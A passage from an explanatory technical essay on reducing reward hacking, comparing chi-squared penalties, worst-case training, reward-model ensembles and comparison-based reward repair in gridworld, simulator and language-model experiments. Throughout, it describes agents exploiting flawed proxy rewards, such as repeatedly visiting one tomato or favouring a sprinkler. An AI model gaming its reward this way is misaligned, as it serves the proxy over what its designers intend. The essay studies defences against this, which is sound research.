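With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and G = 0.9, this is 0.72 − 0.26 = 0.46, compared with 0.38 from the earlier bound. The earlier bound is lower because it treats the whole change in behaviour as a risk, including the part that accounts for the higher proxy return.

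The formula covers only moves that the reference policy sometimes makes. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward of any other move, so even a small amount of time spent on such moves could greatly reduce the true return. The next table shows the true return in the tomato game and the share of time spent on moves that the reference policy never made in 1,000 sample games.

| Agent | True return | Time on unseen moves |
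|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.96 | – |
| Chi-squared penalty | 9.10 | 0.025% |
| Chi-squared penalty, better-trained discriminator | 7.96 | 0.003% |
| Worst-case training | 8.24 | 0.001% |

Worst-case training lowered true return by 0.86 points compared with the original penalty and nearly eliminated the unseen moves. Much of the drop in unseen moves came from training the discriminator for longer, which lowered true return even more.

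The agents were very sensitive to r. When Liu and colleagues set it between 0.2 and 0.6, worst-case training gave true returns of 6.65 to 8.24. At 0.1, and at 0.7 or above, the true return never exceeded 1.02. A high r makes the agent rely too much on the proxy, which could explain the low returns at 0.7 and above. The researchers attribute the poor results at low values to excessive caution, but a perfectly cautious agent would copy the reference policy and score 5.96.

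The training itself probably failed too. The agents were supposed to maximise their worst-case gain. Copying the reference policy gives a worst-case gain of 0, but theirs ranged from −0.72 to −5.49, so all of them did worse than pure imitation. The published guarantees are for policies that maximise this objective, so they don't apply to these agents.

The original chi-squared penalty had a similar problem. With the strengths its formula gives for r between 0.1 and 0.9, the agent's true return stayed below 1. It reached 9.10 only with a strength chosen using the true return.

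Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of the reference policy's moves that someone has labelled with the true reward. If the correlation in a sample of 100 independent moves is 0.4, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55, which would have been accurate enough in the tomato game. Successive moves in a game are not independent, so a real sample would have to be larger.

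Narrowing the set of possible rewards can also reduce the performance lost to caution. If the designer knows which features matter but not their weights, the agent only has to prepare for different weightings of those features. The tomato game has no natural list of features, but a pandemic simulator does. In the simulator, training against the worst weighting gave a true return of −9.90, compared with −11.01 for general worst-case training and −12.01 for the reference policy. The narrower set helps only if it leaves out nothing important. The worst case over weightings was a gain of 0.65 when the list contained only the proxy's features, but a loss of 0.17 when the researchers added political cost, which the proxy had omitted.

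### Asking several reward models

The methods so far treat the proxy reward as equally trustworthy everywhere and limit the agent's departure from a policy. An ensemble gives a separate estimate of trustworthiness for each situation. The designer fits several reward models to the same labels, starting from different random weights or using different samples of the data, and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. An uncertainty discount then lowers the reward where they disagree:

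reward = average of the models − k × standard deviation of the models

Suppose five models give a familiar move rewards of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unfamiliar move rewards of −1, 0, 2, 3 and 6. The unfamiliar move has the higher average, 2 against 1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average (k = 1) lowers the unfamiliar move's reward to −0.45 and the familiar move's to 0.94. A stricter rule uses the lowest of the five rewards.

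This method needs neither a trusted policy nor an estimate of r, but it does need models that make different mistakes. If each model's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n models has an error with variance

v × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

If the models' errors are independent, using five models reduces the typical error by a factor of 2.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.3, and adding more models can't raise it above 1.4. The discount also fails to correct errors that the models share. If all five overrate the sprinkler by 3 points, they agree, so the agent receives the full 3 points.

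The networks' errors are plausibly independent when there are hardly any labels, as in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid, where averaging five networks removed the failures. Networks are more likely to share errors when the labels themselves support a wrong rule.

That happened in a harder version of the tomato game in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill trained five reward networks on comparisons of whole games. The agent earns true reward only on its first visit to each tomato. The game with more visits to tomato squares won many of the first 1,800 comparisons, and the networks learned to reward every visit, so the agent went to one tomato and stayed there.

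The researchers used the networks' disagreement to choose which games to compare, but did not discount the reward where the networks disagreed. A discount would have helped only if the networks had disagreed about repeated visits, and all five had trained on the same misleading pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, likewise found that ensembles reduce reward hacking in language models but don't eliminate it, because all the members can share an error.

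The discount also lowers the reward for unfamiliar moves that happen to be good. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with language models, training on an ensemble raised the true return from 15.97 to only 16.12, while worst-case training reached 16.32 and the chi-squared penalty reached 16.51. They note that designers could combine the approaches by using an ensemble as the proxy and also limiting the agent.

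### Repairing a reward by comparison

If the proxy is mostly right, it may be easier to correct its mistakes than to guard against them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train their agents on

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

Here g is the learned correction, a neural network that can adjust the reward for any move from state s to state s′. It starts at 0. Each round of repair has four steps:

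1. Train an agent on the current repaired reward.
2. Record several games by this agent and the same number by a reference policy.
3. Compare every game by the agent with every game by the reference policy.
4. Fit g again to all the comparisons collected so far.

In the tomato game, 19 recordings of each of the two policies gave 19 × 19 = 361 comparisons per round. A synthetic oracle labelled them with some random error, according to the Bradley-Terry model. Ranking the 38 recordings might be quicker for a person than judging 361 pairs. Because each recording appears in 19 pairs, the comparisons contain less information than 361 independent ones would.

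When the proxy ranks a pair of games wrongly, g can correct the ranking by either raising the reward for the preferred game or lowering it for the other. The same ambiguity arose with the Atari agent on the ladder. The method adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss so that g tends to lower the other game's reward. One term penalises any correction to games in pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The other penalises corrections to the preferred game in pairs that it ranked wrongly.

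These terms suit a proxy whose main fault is overrating something, as in CoastRunners. The reference policy in this version of the tomato game waters only three of the nine tomatoes. When the researchers left out the extra terms, g raised the reward for those three, and the agent copied the reference policy without exploring the rest. When g instead lowers the reward for the sprinkler, the original reward for watering tomatoes remains, so the agent has a reason to look for all nine. Both terms weaken as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the comparisons can eventually outweigh them.

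The contrast with the reference policy also matters. An alternative method learned a correction by comparing the agent's own games with one another. In all of those games the agent headed for the sprinkler, and in the better ones it crossed more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for those few tomatoes, and the agent never visited the others.

After two rounds, or 722 comparisons, the repaired reward produced a substantially higher true return in the tomato game than any alternative, and the agent eventually came close to one trained on the true reward. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and training on the original proxy with an occupancy penalty. The researchers had used the true return to choose the penalty's type and strength, an advantage the repair method didn't have. But the reference policy watered only three tomatoes, so penalising departures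 from it also discouraged the agent from watering the other six. The penalty worked well in the earlier tests, where the reference policy was better.

The reference policy used for repair does not have to be good, because it serves only as a contrast. A randomly initialised one worked about as well. The theory guarantees only that, once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, and this holds only if the labels contain no errors and several other conditions are met.

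It can also stop too soon. Suppose the sprinkler, the reference policy's game, a second game and a third game are truly worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, while the proxy values them at 10, 1, 5 and 4. The first round lowers the reward for the sprinkler, and the agent switches to the second game. This beats the reference policy, as the proxy predicted, so the comparison gives no reason to change the reward again. The agent never tries the third game, which is the best one.

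The proxy must already contain some useful information for the repair to work. When the researchers replaced it with a random network, the repaired reward no longer produced a nearly optimal agent. A proxy that punished the robot for visiting three of the nine tomatoes could still be repaired, but it needed more comparisons. Performance also fell when the researchers made the oracle's labels noisier, so that a pair it had labelled correctly 90 percent of the time was labelled correctly only 75 percent of the time.

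### When longer training undoes the repair

In the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also froze the repaired rewards and trained new agents on them from scratch, first for as long as the earlier agents had trained during the repair and then for longer.

In the insulin task, the proxy prioritises the cost of treatment and the true reward measures the patient's health, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version. Each round of repair used 39 recordings of each policy, or 1,521 comparisons. New agents trained for the original number of steps did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, but the new agents' true return fell with substantially more training. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training left the true return unchanged or improved it.

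The comparisons had corrected the behaviour that agents could reach within the original training time. An agent trained for longer could find situations for which nobody had supplied a comparison, much as the new Atari agents did with frozen reward models. The researchers recommend training a new agent for no longer than the agents used during the repair were trained. Longer training would require further rounds of comparison.
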